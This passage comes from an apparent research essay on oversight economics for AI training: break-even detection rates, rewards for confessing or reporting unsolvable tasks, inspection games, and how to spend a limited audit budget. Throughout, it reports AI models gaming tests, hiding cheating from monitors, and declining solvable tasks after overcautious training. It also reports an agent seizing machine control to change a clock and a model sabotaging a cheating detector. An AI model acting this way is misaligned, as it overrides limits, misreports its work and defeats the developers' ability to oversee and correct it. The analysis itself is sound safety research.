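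This fits Hochberg's condition for concealment. The monitor relied on what the model wrote about its plans, so the gap between d_O and d_K was large. Leaving a plan unwritten is probably easy for a model, so c was probably small. However, Baker and colleagues did not measure these quantities. They concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning and accept worse performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

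OpenAI has made a similar choice for some of its monitors. Hochberg cites an October 2026 report in which the company said that samples flagged by its misalignment monitors keep their rewards and remain in training. OpenAI said it did this to avoid the risk of teaching models to conceal misbehaviour.

A flag that cannot change the reward adds nothing to the detection probability, so training continues to reinforce any deception that earns reward, including deception the developer knows about. But training also gives the policy no incentive to hide that deception from these monitors. In Hochberg's example, overt cheating earns 0.99 without a penalty and concealed cheating earns 0.97, so training slightly favours overt cheating, which the monitor detects 90% of the time. The developer can then use the flags to find and repair the tasks that reward cheating.

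The choice makes most sense if the developer carries out those repairs and does not also use the flags in a way that selects for hiding. Hochberg points out that choosing which version of a model to release is also selection. If a developer repeatedly discards the versions with the most flags, some of those that remain may only be better at avoiding flags.

OpenAI has not given up penalties altogether. After the Hugging Face attack, it began expanding its graders to score how a model completes a task as well as whether it does. If these graders reduce the reward for misbehaviour, Hochberg's conditions apply to them, and models may learn to hide misbehaviour from the graders while the monitors stay outside training. The monitors would then be useful only if they could still detect what the graders miss. This is not guaranteed. In an experiment Hochberg cites, models trained to evade one detector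 also evaded some detectors that were not used in their training.

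## Paying for honest reports and removing the reward for cheating

The break-even detection probability depends on what honest work earns, so a developer can also lower it by paying more for honesty. Suppose that success earns 1, a detected false report earns 0, and an honest admission of failure earns r instead of nothing. The break-even point is then

d* = failure rate × (1 − r)

A reward of r = 0.5 for admitting failure lowers d* from 90% to 45% for a model that solves one task in ten, but only from 10% to 5% for a model that solves nine in ten. The reward therefore lowers d* most on tasks the model is likely to fail. If r were 1, d* would be zero, but admitting failure would then earn as much as succeeding, and training would give the model no incentive to solve anything.

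### Self-reporting and leniency

Environmental and safety regulators often rely on firms to report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority doesn't have to detect offenders who come forward, and those offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

For example, suppose an offence has a 1/3 chance of detection and a penalty of 3. A risk-neutral offender expects to lose 1, so they will confess if the penalty for confessing is slightly less than 1. The expected penalty is almost the same as before, so deterrence hardly changes, but the authority saves the expense of looking for that offender.

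In training, a confessed deception would have to earn more than a silent one and less than honest work. In the earlier example, honesty earns 1 and silent deception earns 2 − 3d on average. If the monitor catches half of silent deceptions, they earn 0.5 on average, and any reward between 0.5 and 1 for a confessed deception meets both conditions. If it catches only a fifth, they earn 1.4, so a reward large enough to produce confessions would also make deceiving and then confessing earn more than honesty. Rewards for confession can therefore reduce the resources needed to run a good monitor, but they can't replace the monitor.

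The best-known leniency programmes are for cartels, in which firms secretly agree to fix prices. In the United States, the first member to report the cartel can avoid prosecution, and often so can its employees. In 2009 the economist Nathan Miller estimated from twenty years of American cases that leniency had raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and reduced the formation rate by 59%. These figures depend on a model of cartel behaviour, because nobody can count undiscovered cartels.

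Leniency works partly because each cartel member fears that another will confess first, and there is no such rivalry between attempts at a training task. However, if a model reports a faulty test in one attempt, the developer can repair the test for all later attempts, much as one confession exposes a whole cartel.

In December 2025 OpenAI described a way of training models to confess. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) describes the method as using reinforcement learning and a dedicated channel through which the model reports its own misbehaviour afterwards. If a developer leaves the reward for the task unchanged after a confession, the model loses nothing by confessing, but training continues to reinforce the misbehaviour, so the developer would still have to use the confessions to repair the tasks.

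### Bonuses and fines

Economists use the *inspection game* to compare rewards for compliance with punishments for non-compliance. In the game, a worker chooses between high and low effort while an employer decides whether to pay for an inspection. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) explain that standard theory surprisingly predicts that fines deter low effort but bonuses encourage low effort.

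A simplified version shows why. Suppose the wage is 10, an inspection costs 2, and a worker caught shirking gets no wage. Inspections pay for themselves only if the worker shirks at least 20% of the time. If the worker shirked less, the employer would stop inspecting and shirking would become safe, so theory predicts a rate of 20%. If the employer must also pay a bonus of 5 whenever an inspection finds high effort, inspections become more expensive and the predicted rate rises to 47%. If a worker caught shirking instead pays the employer a fine of 5, the predicted rate falls to 13%.

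In the experiment, fines deterred low effort but bonuses did not make people work harder, according to *Bankers, beware*, a research briefing by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues. Employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although workers earned less than they did without fines.

The theoretical case against bonuses assumes that an employer inspects less when inspections cost more. If a developer commits to a fixed rate of checking, a bonus raises the reward for honesty.

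Under GRPO, a bonus and a fine can have identical effects. In the earlier Lua group, a fine of 1 for the detected false report gave each of the five admissions an advantage of −0.21 and the false report −1.88. A bonus of 0.5 for each admission, with no fine, gives the same advantages, because the three reward levels are evenly spaced in both cases. If the monitor misses the false report, the admissions get −0.77 and the false report +1.29 with or without the bonus, because dividing by the spread of rewards cancels the bonus's effect.

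On an unsolvable task with seven admissions and one false report, the break-even detection probability is therefore 1/2 for any reward for an admission between 0 and 1. The incentive to deceive disappears only when that reward reaches 1, the same as the reward for an undetected false report.

### Repairing the task

Hochberg analyses two alternatives to relying on a penalty alone. One is to repair the flaw that lets cheating earn a reward, for example by making test files read-only and scoring solutions on tests the agent never sees. In the notation of the earlier example, overt cheating then earns −k and concealed cheating earns −c − k, regardless of what the monitor detects. Hiding the cheating lowers the payoff by c and brings no benefit, so training never favours it.

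The attempts may still take a long time to disappear from unsolvable tasks, because only the small cost k discourages them. With Hochberg's example values, overt cheating would take about 92 units of training time to halve relative to giving up, whereas under the penalty, concealed cheating overtook overt cheating in 5 units.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested partial repairs on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so any pass was a cheat. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped the models from editing the tests, but models could still write code that recognised the test inputs or redefine equality so that every comparison succeeded. Because this was an evaluation, it shows what the repairs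 block but not what a model would learn if trained under them.

A developer can repair only the flaws it knows about. Hochberg notes that developers find many of these flaws through their monitors, so repeated repairs may also favour cheating that the monitors miss. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that the scale of training makes it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable as intended.

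In one such training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward. A report that the task was broken would have been more useful to OpenAI.

### Paying for reports of unsolvable tasks

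Hochberg's other alternative keeps the penalty and adds a reward r for reporting that a task is unsolvable. The developer checks a share s of the reports and pays nothing for those that turn out to be false. Let w be the agent's belief that the task is unsolvable. If the agent is right, the report earns r whether or not the developer checks it. If the task is solvable, the report earns r only when nobody checks, so its average reward is

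w × r + (1 − w)(1 − s) × r = r[1 − s(1 − w)]

Reporting pays more than concealed cheating if this exceeds the payoff of concealed cheating, which was 0.87 in the earlier example.

Suppose r is 1 and the developer checks 20% of reports. If the agent thinks a task has an 80% chance of being unsolvable, a report earns 0.96 on average and honest work earns 0.19, so reporting earns the most. If it thinks the chance is 20%, a report earns 0.84 and honest work earns 0.76, but concealed cheating earns more than either. If it thinks the chance is 5%, honest work earns the most, at 0.90. The table shows which behaviour earns the most at other rates of checking.

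| Share of reports checked | Honest work pays best | Concealed cheating pays best | Reporting pays best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | never | never | at every w |
| 10% | w below 5% | never | w above 5% |
| 14% | w below 8% | never | w above 8% |
| 20% | w below 8% | w from 8% to 35% | w above 35% |
| 50% | w below 8% | w from 8% to 74% | w above 74% |
| 100% | w below 8% | w from 8% to 87% | w above 87% |

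If reports that a task is unsolvable are checked too little, the agent gives up on tasks it could probably have solved, and falsely claiming that a task is unsolvable is also deception. Too much checking puts an uncertain agent at risk of losing the reward for a report made in good faith, which makes secret cheating the better option.

The best rate in this example is about 14%, but the developer can't calculate it without knowing how often the monitor misses concealed cheating. The monitor actually catches 10% of it. A developer who thought it caught 30% would check 47% of reports, and concealed cheating would then earn the most reward whenever w was between 8% and 72%.

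Even with suitable rewards for honest reports, training may not produce them. Hochberg simulated a small network that had information about which tasks were solvable, with 20% of reports checked. When the same network handled every task, 50 of 100 runs still had mostly concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks after 8,000 updates, compared with 4 of 100 when each kind of task had its own network. All 50 runs that used the Adam optimiser had mostly concealed cheating on these tasks.

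A possible reason is that 70% of the tasks were solvable. On those tasks a report earned 0.80 and honest work 0.95, so training discouraged reports, and the shared weights carried this effect over to the unsolvable tasks, where concealed cheating meanwhile became established. When Hochberg introduced the reward for reports before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports. These were tiny networks with four possible actions, but a developer can easily change the order of the two measures.

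### Giving agents a way to stop

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the July attack, because the agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible. The company is expanding the graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. According to its technical report, it also plans to train models to be more honest about their actions, uncertainty and possible failures. These plans provide no evidence yet about how well the rewards work.

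The evidence is better on what models do when developers offer them a way to stop, with no extra training. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini told agents that they could end an attempt by flagging it for human intervention. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checkers or test data, and varied whether the models had a tool for reporting faults and a written policy against cheating. Cheating meant editing the tests or submitting canned answers. Each figure in the table covers 360 attempts.

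| Condition | Attempts with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely, and the share of problems solved did not detectably change. The instructions also said that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of this advice. Nine problems are too few to represent coding tasks in general.

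The models often noticed a fault without telling anyone. Across all of Gomez's conditions, they raised a concern in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of attempts, but in their submitted answers in only 12%. With both the tool and the policy, they filed a report in 26% of attempts. Training can reinforce only the reports a model makes, so a model that already reports many faults is less likely to repeat the outcome in Hochberg's simulations, where concealed cheating became common before reports did.

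### Reporting failure too readily

These rewards may teach a model to give up on tasks it can solve, and Hochberg's simulations support this objection. Networks that could not tell which tasks were solvable reported every task as unsolvable, even when the developer checked 14% of reports and introduced the reward from the start. With 30% of tasks unsolvable, a report earned 0.90 on average and honest work earned 0.67.

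Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found a similar problem in language models. They rewarded correct answers with 1, penalised wrong ones and gave 0 for declining to answer. Training included enough hard questions that answering every question earned a negative average reward. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 separate questions, which it answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training updates, its median probability of choosing to answer them fell from almost 100% to below 1%.

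The hard questions had taught the model to decline the easy ones too. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median rate of declining stayed at 100%. Recovery is difficult because the reward signal and the usual pull towards a reference model both scale with p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering, so both are weak when the model rarely answers. When p is 0.01%, they are about 2,500 times weaker than at 50%. A larger model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 updates. As a model learns to decline, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching only the reward would see an improvement.

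The spillover can therefore go in either direction. In Hochberg's network, solvable tasks suppressed honest reports on unsolvable ones, while in the language model, hard questions suppressed correct answers to easy ones.

One response is to adjust the reward for giving up. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a fixed reward for stopping to control how often a model abstains. *TIAR* (2026) instead ties the reward to the model's success rate on each question. Declining earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This discourages a model from declining easy questions, but undetected cheating would also lower the reward for honest reports. If the model cheated successfully in half its attempts at an unsolvable task, an honest report would earn 0. If it cheated successfully in all its other attempts, the report would earn −1.

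Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline during training. The model must answer every question and state its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. The confidence score is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.79 on average if it states 30%, and 0.43 if it states 90%. Training also needs a large enough separate reward for correct answers. Otherwise, a model could answer a hard question wrongly on purpose, state a confidence of zero and score 1.

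With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But the method relies on a correct record of which answers were right. If the tests for the Lua upgrade accept special cases for the failing inputs, the model will learn to predict whether its work will pass the tests rather than whether it works.

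Better detection reduces the risk of excessive reporting because a smaller reward is enough to make reporting better for the agent than concealed cheating. If the monitor in Hochberg's example caught half of all concealed cheating, such cheating would earn only 0.47. The developer could then give a reward of 0.6 for each report without checking any of them. The agent would earn the most by working honestly on tasks with up to a 37% chance of being unsolvable and reporting the rest.

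## The overseer's own incentive to keep checking

The calculations so far assume that the developer sets a rate of checking and keeps to it. But checking is expensive, and an overseer who finds nothing month after month has a reason to do less of it, even though misconduct becomes worthwhile if nobody checks. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example in *Relational Enforcement*. From the early 2000s, the US aviation regulator saved money by trusting manufacturers to certify more of their own work, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of it. Two crashes of the new aircraft then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on "grossly insufficient oversight".

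### The inspection game

The employer and worker in the earlier comparison of bonuses and fines were playing a version of this inspection game. In the general form, an offender gains g from a violation and incurs a penalty P if an inspector checks. An inspection costs the inspector k and earns a reward R if it finds a violation. P is larger than g, and R is larger than k.

The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. If both sides make fixed choices, one of them can always gain by switching. When the offender always violates, the inspector does better to inspect every time. When the inspector always inspects, the offender does better to comply, and when the offender always complies, the inspector does better to stop inspecting.

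Let v be the probability of a violation and c the probability of an inspection. Inspecting earns vR − k on average and not inspecting earns 0, so the inspector is indifferent when

v = k / R

A violation earns g − cP on average and compliance earns 0, so the offender is indifferent when

c = g / P

The first formula, which gives the violation rate, does not depend on the offender's gain or the penalty. The second, which gives the inspection rate, is the same as the break-even detection probability when inspections never miss a violation. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the inspection rate but does not change the violation rate.

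The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result against Becker's model, which holds the probability of detection fixed when the penalty changes. His *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) treated crime as a game between criminals and the police, and *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reached the same conclusion with two more elaborate models, one of which left each side uncertain about the other. On this theory, the way to reduce crime is to change the inspector's incentives, by making inspections cheaper or rewarding successful ones more.

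### What people do in the laboratory

Heiko Rauhut tested the prediction on 196 people in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). Half of the participants could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could give up 5 points to check and received 10 for finding a theft. The penalty for theft was 6 points in fifteen rounds and 25 in the other fifteen, and the order varied between sessions. The table uses figures from *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009). The observed ranges cover the middle half of the round averages.

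| Penalty | Inspections, predicted | Inspections, observed | Thefts, predicted | Thefts, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, then raised | 83% | 48–56% | 50% | 54–66% |
| 25, after the rise | 20% | 31–40% | 50% | 33–46% |
| 25, then lowered | 20% | 42–56% | 50% | 44–52% |
| 6, after the fall | 83% | 54–64% | 50% | 64–72% |

Inspectors checked less when the penalty was larger, but the drop was much smaller than predicted, and theft also fell. Tsebelis was therefore right that penalties affect inspectors but wrong, at least for these participants, that they don't affect offenders.

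Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who learned from experience. When the simulated players made no errors, their average behaviour matched the theory, but the rates of theft and inspection swung widely around the average. Simulated players whose decisions were about half random behaved much more like the participants. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter people because people are not fully rational, which reverses the usual argument.

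A more recent experiment found that enforcers sometimes check more when penalties are heavier. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three, in which one member could take money meant for the German Red Cross and another chose how likely detection would be. Enforcers tended to pay for more detection at higher sanctions when a participant had chosen the sanction, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. They earned nothing for catching anyone, so they presumably cared about the donation or about punishing the taker. The inspector in Tsebelis's game has no such motive. An overseer's response to a larger penalty thus seems to depend on why the overseer checks.

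### Committing to a rate of checking

The result also depends on the inspector being free to stop checking. Suppose an inspector in Rauhut's experiment made a binding promise to check 21% of the time. With a penalty of 25, theft would earn 5 − 0.21 × 25, or −0.25, so a rational thief would give it up. With a penalty of 6, the promised rate would have to be about 84% to deter theft. A larger penalty therefore lets an overseer who can commit inspect less often without causing more violations, much as Becker argued.

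An inspector rewarded only for catches would not want to make this promise. The inspector would lose 1.05 points a round by keeping it and never earn a reward, but would lose nothing on average in the mixed equilibrium. The promise makes sense for someone the violations themselves harm, as deception harms a developer.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use over a longer period, as in arms control. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain, a result that goes back to Michael Maschler's work in 1966. The commitment has to be credible, so von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or similar device to decide each time whether to inspect, with a probability the other side can verify.

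If an inspector cannot commit to random inspections, nobody can tell whether it skipped one or none was due. Wagner and Knoepfle show that such an inspector may do better with a predictable timetable, because everyone can see when it misses a date, and it then loses its reputation for vigilance. This works in their model because non-compliance lasts long enough for a later inspection to find it. They also mention that random inspections can be made credible by having one body plan them and another carry them out, or by publishing records that anyone can verify.

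Within a single training run, it is easy to commit to checking, because the training program can select episodes for audit at random, at a rate written into its settings. However, the people who choose those settings might become complacent.

In the earlier log-odds example where d* is 1/3, a monitor that catches half of all deceptions takes about 184 updates to reduce deception from 50% of episodes to 1%. If the developer then decides the problem is solved and lets the detection probability fall to 10%, deception returns to 50% after about 131 updates. A developer who kept adjusting the checks to recent findings could repeat this cycle indefinitely, like the error-free players in Rauhut and Junker's simulation.

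### When the auditor is also a trained model

Human reviewers are slow, so a developer may want a second model to do the checking and may train that model too. It then has incentives of its own. Agarwal and colleagues, whose solver and auditor appeared earlier, analyse this case. Their solver gains an extra utility Ω from misbehaving, for instance because ordinary training has taught it to prefer a plausible guess to an admission of ignorance. It earns r_A if the auditor stays away or finds nothing wrong, and r_M if an audit exposes it. The *deterrence margin* is

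(audit probability) × (r_A − r_M) − Ω

When it is positive, training pushes the solver towards good behaviour, and when it is negative, towards misbehaviour. It is zero at the break-even audit probability, Ω / (r_A − r_M), which is also the equilibrium audit rate.

With Ω at 0.3 and a gap of 1.5 between the two rewards, the equilibrium audit rate is 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If the developer doubles the gap to 3, the rate falls to 10%. The share of good behaviour does not change, because it depends on the auditor's rewards:

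(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If the overseer gains 1 for each catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.2 for each false alarm, the solver behaves well 75% of the time at either gap. Raising the reward for a catch to 3 increases this to 91%.

Agarwal and colleagues doubt that training would settle at this equilibrium, because two models that adjust gradually to each other can circle around it. A developer would also prefer a different outcome, in which the solver behaves well and the auditor seldom needs to act, but with fixed rewards each model would then have an incentive to change its behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A controller chooses one of eight reward tables, both models train with it for a while, and the controller measures the result on separate tasks before choosing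 again. It uses Thompson sampling, which favours tables that have done well recently but keeps trying the others. It scores a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone as 1, an error the auditor catches as 0.5, declining to answer as 0.1 and an error the auditor misses as −1.

They tested this on programming problems, using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined. The auditor read the program and wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or stayed silent. The table gives the share of all attempts at 200 held-out tasks that ended in a wrong program. Agarwal and colleagues call these hallucinations, though they include ordinary coding mistakes.

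| Method of training | Wrong programs |
| --- | --- |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, rewards of 0 or 1 only | 60.8% |
| Both models, default rewards throughout | 59.8% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

The adaptive run started at 61.9%, and its final rate is 52% below that of the best alternative. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, it produced wrong programs 56.75% of the time, 32% below the 84% rate of the run with rewards of 0 or 1.

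Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt the held-out tasks it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all tasks, so it had mostly declined tasks it would have failed. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining did far worse, declining 97.5% of the held-out attempts and every LiveCodeBench task. Che and colleagues found a similar collapse. The adaptive run declined less often, but on LiveCodeBench it still declined so often that it solved fewer tasks than the run with rewards of 0 or 1, and it scored worse than the untrained model on the researchers' measure of value.

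The run with default rewards is the clearest example of an overseer that stops checking. Partway through training, its auditor was silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the auditor had too little reason to inspect once correct programs became common. However, about 60% of the solver's attempts at held-out tasks were still wrong at the end, so the auditor still had many errors to catch. The reward table suggests a simpler cause. The auditor received a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but no penalty for staying silent about a wrong program.

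The auditor's silence also left the solver with no reason to decline a task. Under the default rewards, declining earned 0.1, and so did a wrong program that nobody caught, so declining never earned more on average than submitting a program. If the auditor had caught half of the wrong programs, and each of those had earned the solver −1, declining would have had the higher expected reward on any task with less than a 38% chance of success.

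It is less clear that the controller succeeded by choosing well. Over 80 rounds it used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. Rotating the tables might have worked as well, but no baseline tested this, since each kept one table throughout. Each method also had only one training run.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a further safeguard, which they did not test. A trusted judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of those it passes. If the judge found an error in a passed answer, both models would lose reward, so the auditor could no longer avoid losses by flagging nothing. If the judge reviewed 10% of passed answers and made no mistakes, a solver that gains 0.3 from misbehaving would lose more than that on average whenever the gap between its rewards exceeded 3, even if the auditor never flagged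 anything.

Counting the auditor's catches is a poor substitute for such reviews. An auditor flags 5% of episodes if it catches half of all deceptions when 10% of episodes are deceptive, or a tenth of them when half of episodes are deceptive. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only the number of offenders its agent detects, and finds that when two levels of monitoring produce the same number, the authority can get only the lower one. A heavier expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can obtain.

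### More flags than people can review

Repetition doesn't make an automated monitor less reliable, and running it on every episode may cost little. If so, the main limit is how many flags people can review. Suppose a training run produces 10,000 episodes a day, 1% of them deceptive, and reviewers can examine 100 flagged episodes a day, chosen at random. An episode loses reward only if a reviewer confirms the flag.

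| Deceptions flagged | Honest episodes flagged | Flags per day | Deceptions confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5% | 575 | 14% |
| 95% | 5% | 590 | 16% |
| 95% | 10% | 1,085 | 9% |
| 80% | 1% | 179 | 45% |

The last column is the detection probability that matters for training. Making the monitor more sensitive barely raises it, and lowers it if the monitor also flags more honest episodes. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% more than triples it, enough to pass the break-even point of 1/3 in the earlier example. Keeping unread flags for later doesn't solve the problem, because in the first row the backlog grows by 475 a day. After ten days, a new flag would wait about seven weeks for a reviewer, and the algorithm would have used the reward long before then.

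Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion about regulators. In their model, a firm that has been caught can pay to redesign its harmful conduct, and the regulator must then detect the new version from scratch. Extra monitoring reduces total harm only if the investment passes a threshold. Below it, the regulator may only add to its workload by catching new versions of the same violation. The threshold rises if the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper. When the people reviewing flags have no spare time, the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. A policy that learns new forms of deception is similar to a firm that keeps redesigning its conduct.

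Congestion also makes it harder to justify keeping the reviewers once training starts to work. If deception in the first row falls from 1% of episodes to 0.1%, the monitor still raises about 500 flags a day, nearly all on honest work. Reviewers would confirm one or two deceptions in every hundred flags they read, and a manager looking for savings could easily conclude that review is no longer needed.

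## Where to spend a limited oversight budget

A developer with a fixed number of audits has to decide which tasks to audit and when, how predictable to make the audits, and which monitor to use. These choices matter because audits that leave the detection probability below the break-even level slow the spread of deception but don't stop it.

Suppose a training run produces 1,000 episodes a day and the developer can pay for 200 audits, each of which finds any deception in the episode. As before, honesty earns 1, undetected deception 2 and detected deception −1, so d* is 1/3. If the developer spreads the audits evenly, the detection probability is 20% and deception earns 1.4 on average, which is more than honesty. If the developer instead audits 40% of the episodes on half of the tasks, deception earns 0.8 on average on those tasks and training favours honesty there, but deception earns 2 on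 the other half because none of those episodes are audited.

### Concentrating audits on some tasks

Economists have found the same threshold in policing. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example with 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but cannot tell the two groups apart. If they check people at random, everyone has a 50% chance of escaping a check, so all 50 potential offenders offend. If half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue, the police can instead check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes. Then everyone with brown eyes obeys the law, and only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes offend.

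In the general version, a citizen who gains x from a crime commits it if x exceeds pT, where p is the chance of a check and T is the penalty. Plotting crime against policing gives a curve. The police can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve by dividing the population into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one. This division reduces crime if the line runs below the curve. The police never need more than two levels of coverage, because each line joins only two points. If each extra check prevents less crime than the last, the curve lies below all such lines and even coverage is best.

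In the long run, a policy in training deceives almost always below d* and almost never above it. The best split therefore gives some episodes no coverage and the rest coverage just above a third, so 200 audits can protect almost 600 episodes. The developer would want some margin, though, because at 35% coverage deception earns 0.95, and training corrects the policy at only a quarter of the speed it would at 40%.

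Oversight needs to be concentrated only if the budget is too small to reach the threshold everywhere. If detected deception earned −4 instead of −1, d* would be 1/6 and uniform coverage of 20% would be enough. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) similarly argues that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the desired action difficult, so pupils who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test will cover. In training, the equivalent of this difficulty is a low reward for honest work, which raises d*.

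The gain from concentration also takes time to appear. Deception's lead over honesty averages 0.4 across all tasks under either plan. With even coverage it is 0.4 on every task, and with concentrated coverage it is −0.2 on half the tasks and 1 on the other half. The table uses the earlier log-odds model, in which deception starts at 1% of episodes and a lead of 1 raises its log-odds by 0.05 per update.

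| Updates | Deceptive episodes, even coverage | Audited half | Unaudited half | All episodes, concentrated coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7% | 0.4% | 60% | 30% |
| 200 | 36% | 0.1% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 300 | 80% | under 0.1% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 400 | 97% | under 0.1% | almost 100% | 50% |

For roughly the first 230 updates, concentrating the audits leads to more deception than spreading them. The total number of deceptive episodes since the start stays higher until about update 360. A developer planning a short run, or expecting to improve the monitor soon, may therefore do better to spread the audits, which delays deception everywhere.

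### What happens on the tasks left out

Concentrating audits works only if the policy can tell the audited tasks from the others, just as the citizens in Eeckhout and colleagues' model know how closely the police watch their group. If the developer picks 500 episodes at random from a set of similar tasks, the policy faces a 20% detection probability on all of them. But a policy that can tell the tasks apart can also learn to deceive on the unaudited half.

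Another condition is that members of one group cannot move to another. A policy can often break this condition by changing how an episode looks. For example, if the developer audits only episodes in which the policy edits a test file, the policy can learn to put its special cases elsewhere. The groups should depend on something the policy cannot influence, such as the source of the task or the tools the developer provides.

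The Belgian police meet these conditions fairly well when they announce speed checks. In the province of East Flanders, they named a stretch of highway and a six-hour window in advance, and drivers' alternative was a slower country road. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that on one major highway a driver had about a 25% chance of passing an active camera during an announced window, compared with 1% to 2% without an announcement. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of tickets the police could issue more than doubled. The share of possible windows with announced controls rose from 1.2% to 6.2%, but the intensity within a window hardly changed. This matches the theory, which predicts that a larger budget should extend heavy coverage to more people rather than make it heavier.

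That is evidence about how the police behaved. The raw figures on drivers are less clear. In 2002 cameras caught 3.2% of vehicles speeding during announced controls and 4.2% during unannounced ones. In the first half of 2003 they caught 1.8% during announced controls and 1.2% during unannounced ones. These rates do not account for differences between roads or times of day.

Leaving tasks unaudited carries a further risk in training that it does not carry in policing, because audited and unaudited tasks share one set of weights. Hochberg describes a study in which Anthropic researchers told models how to cheat, and the models then learned to cheat in real coding environments. When the researchers asked the model in the main experiment to write a classifier for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the classifier in 12% of trials. Standard safety training then made the models behave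 well in chat-like tests, but they remained misaligned on agentic tasks. In this study, bad behavior spread beyond the tasks where the models learned it, and safety training only partly corrected it. A developer who leaves half of the tasks unaudited should therefore not count on honesty learned on the other half to prevent similar problems.

The developer can avoid this by not training on the unaudited tasks. With a d* of 1/3, 200 perfect audits a day are enough for at most about 600 training episodes. Discarding the other 400 wastes computing time and slows learning, but it leaves no tasks on which deception increases expected reward. This is sensible if audits cost much more than episodes. Tasks can stay in training without audits if the developer can fix their reward so that cheating gains nothing.

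### Auditing some claims more than others

A developer can also vary the audit rate with what the agent claims. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an authority that pays people according to their reports, such as a benefits office whose applicants must own less than $2,000. A false report k earns pay(k) if nobody checks it, and an audit costs the person pen(k). If the authority audits such reports with probability p, a false one is worth

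pay(k) − p × pen(k)

on average. People report honestly if the truth pays more than the most valuable false report, and everyone else makes that false report. Auditing one tempting claim heavily is therefore wasteful if another claim is still worth more. To make all the tempting claims worth the same amount u, the authority sets

p = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

and does not audit claims that pay less than u.

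Suppose a coding agent's reward depends on how much of a task it says it has completed, and a detected false report earns −1. The table shows the audit rates that reduce every false claim to the same expected value.

| Claim | Reward if believed | Audit rate for u = 0 | Audit rate for u = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter finished | 0.25 | 20% | 4% |
| Half finished | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| Completely finished | 1 | 50% | 40% |

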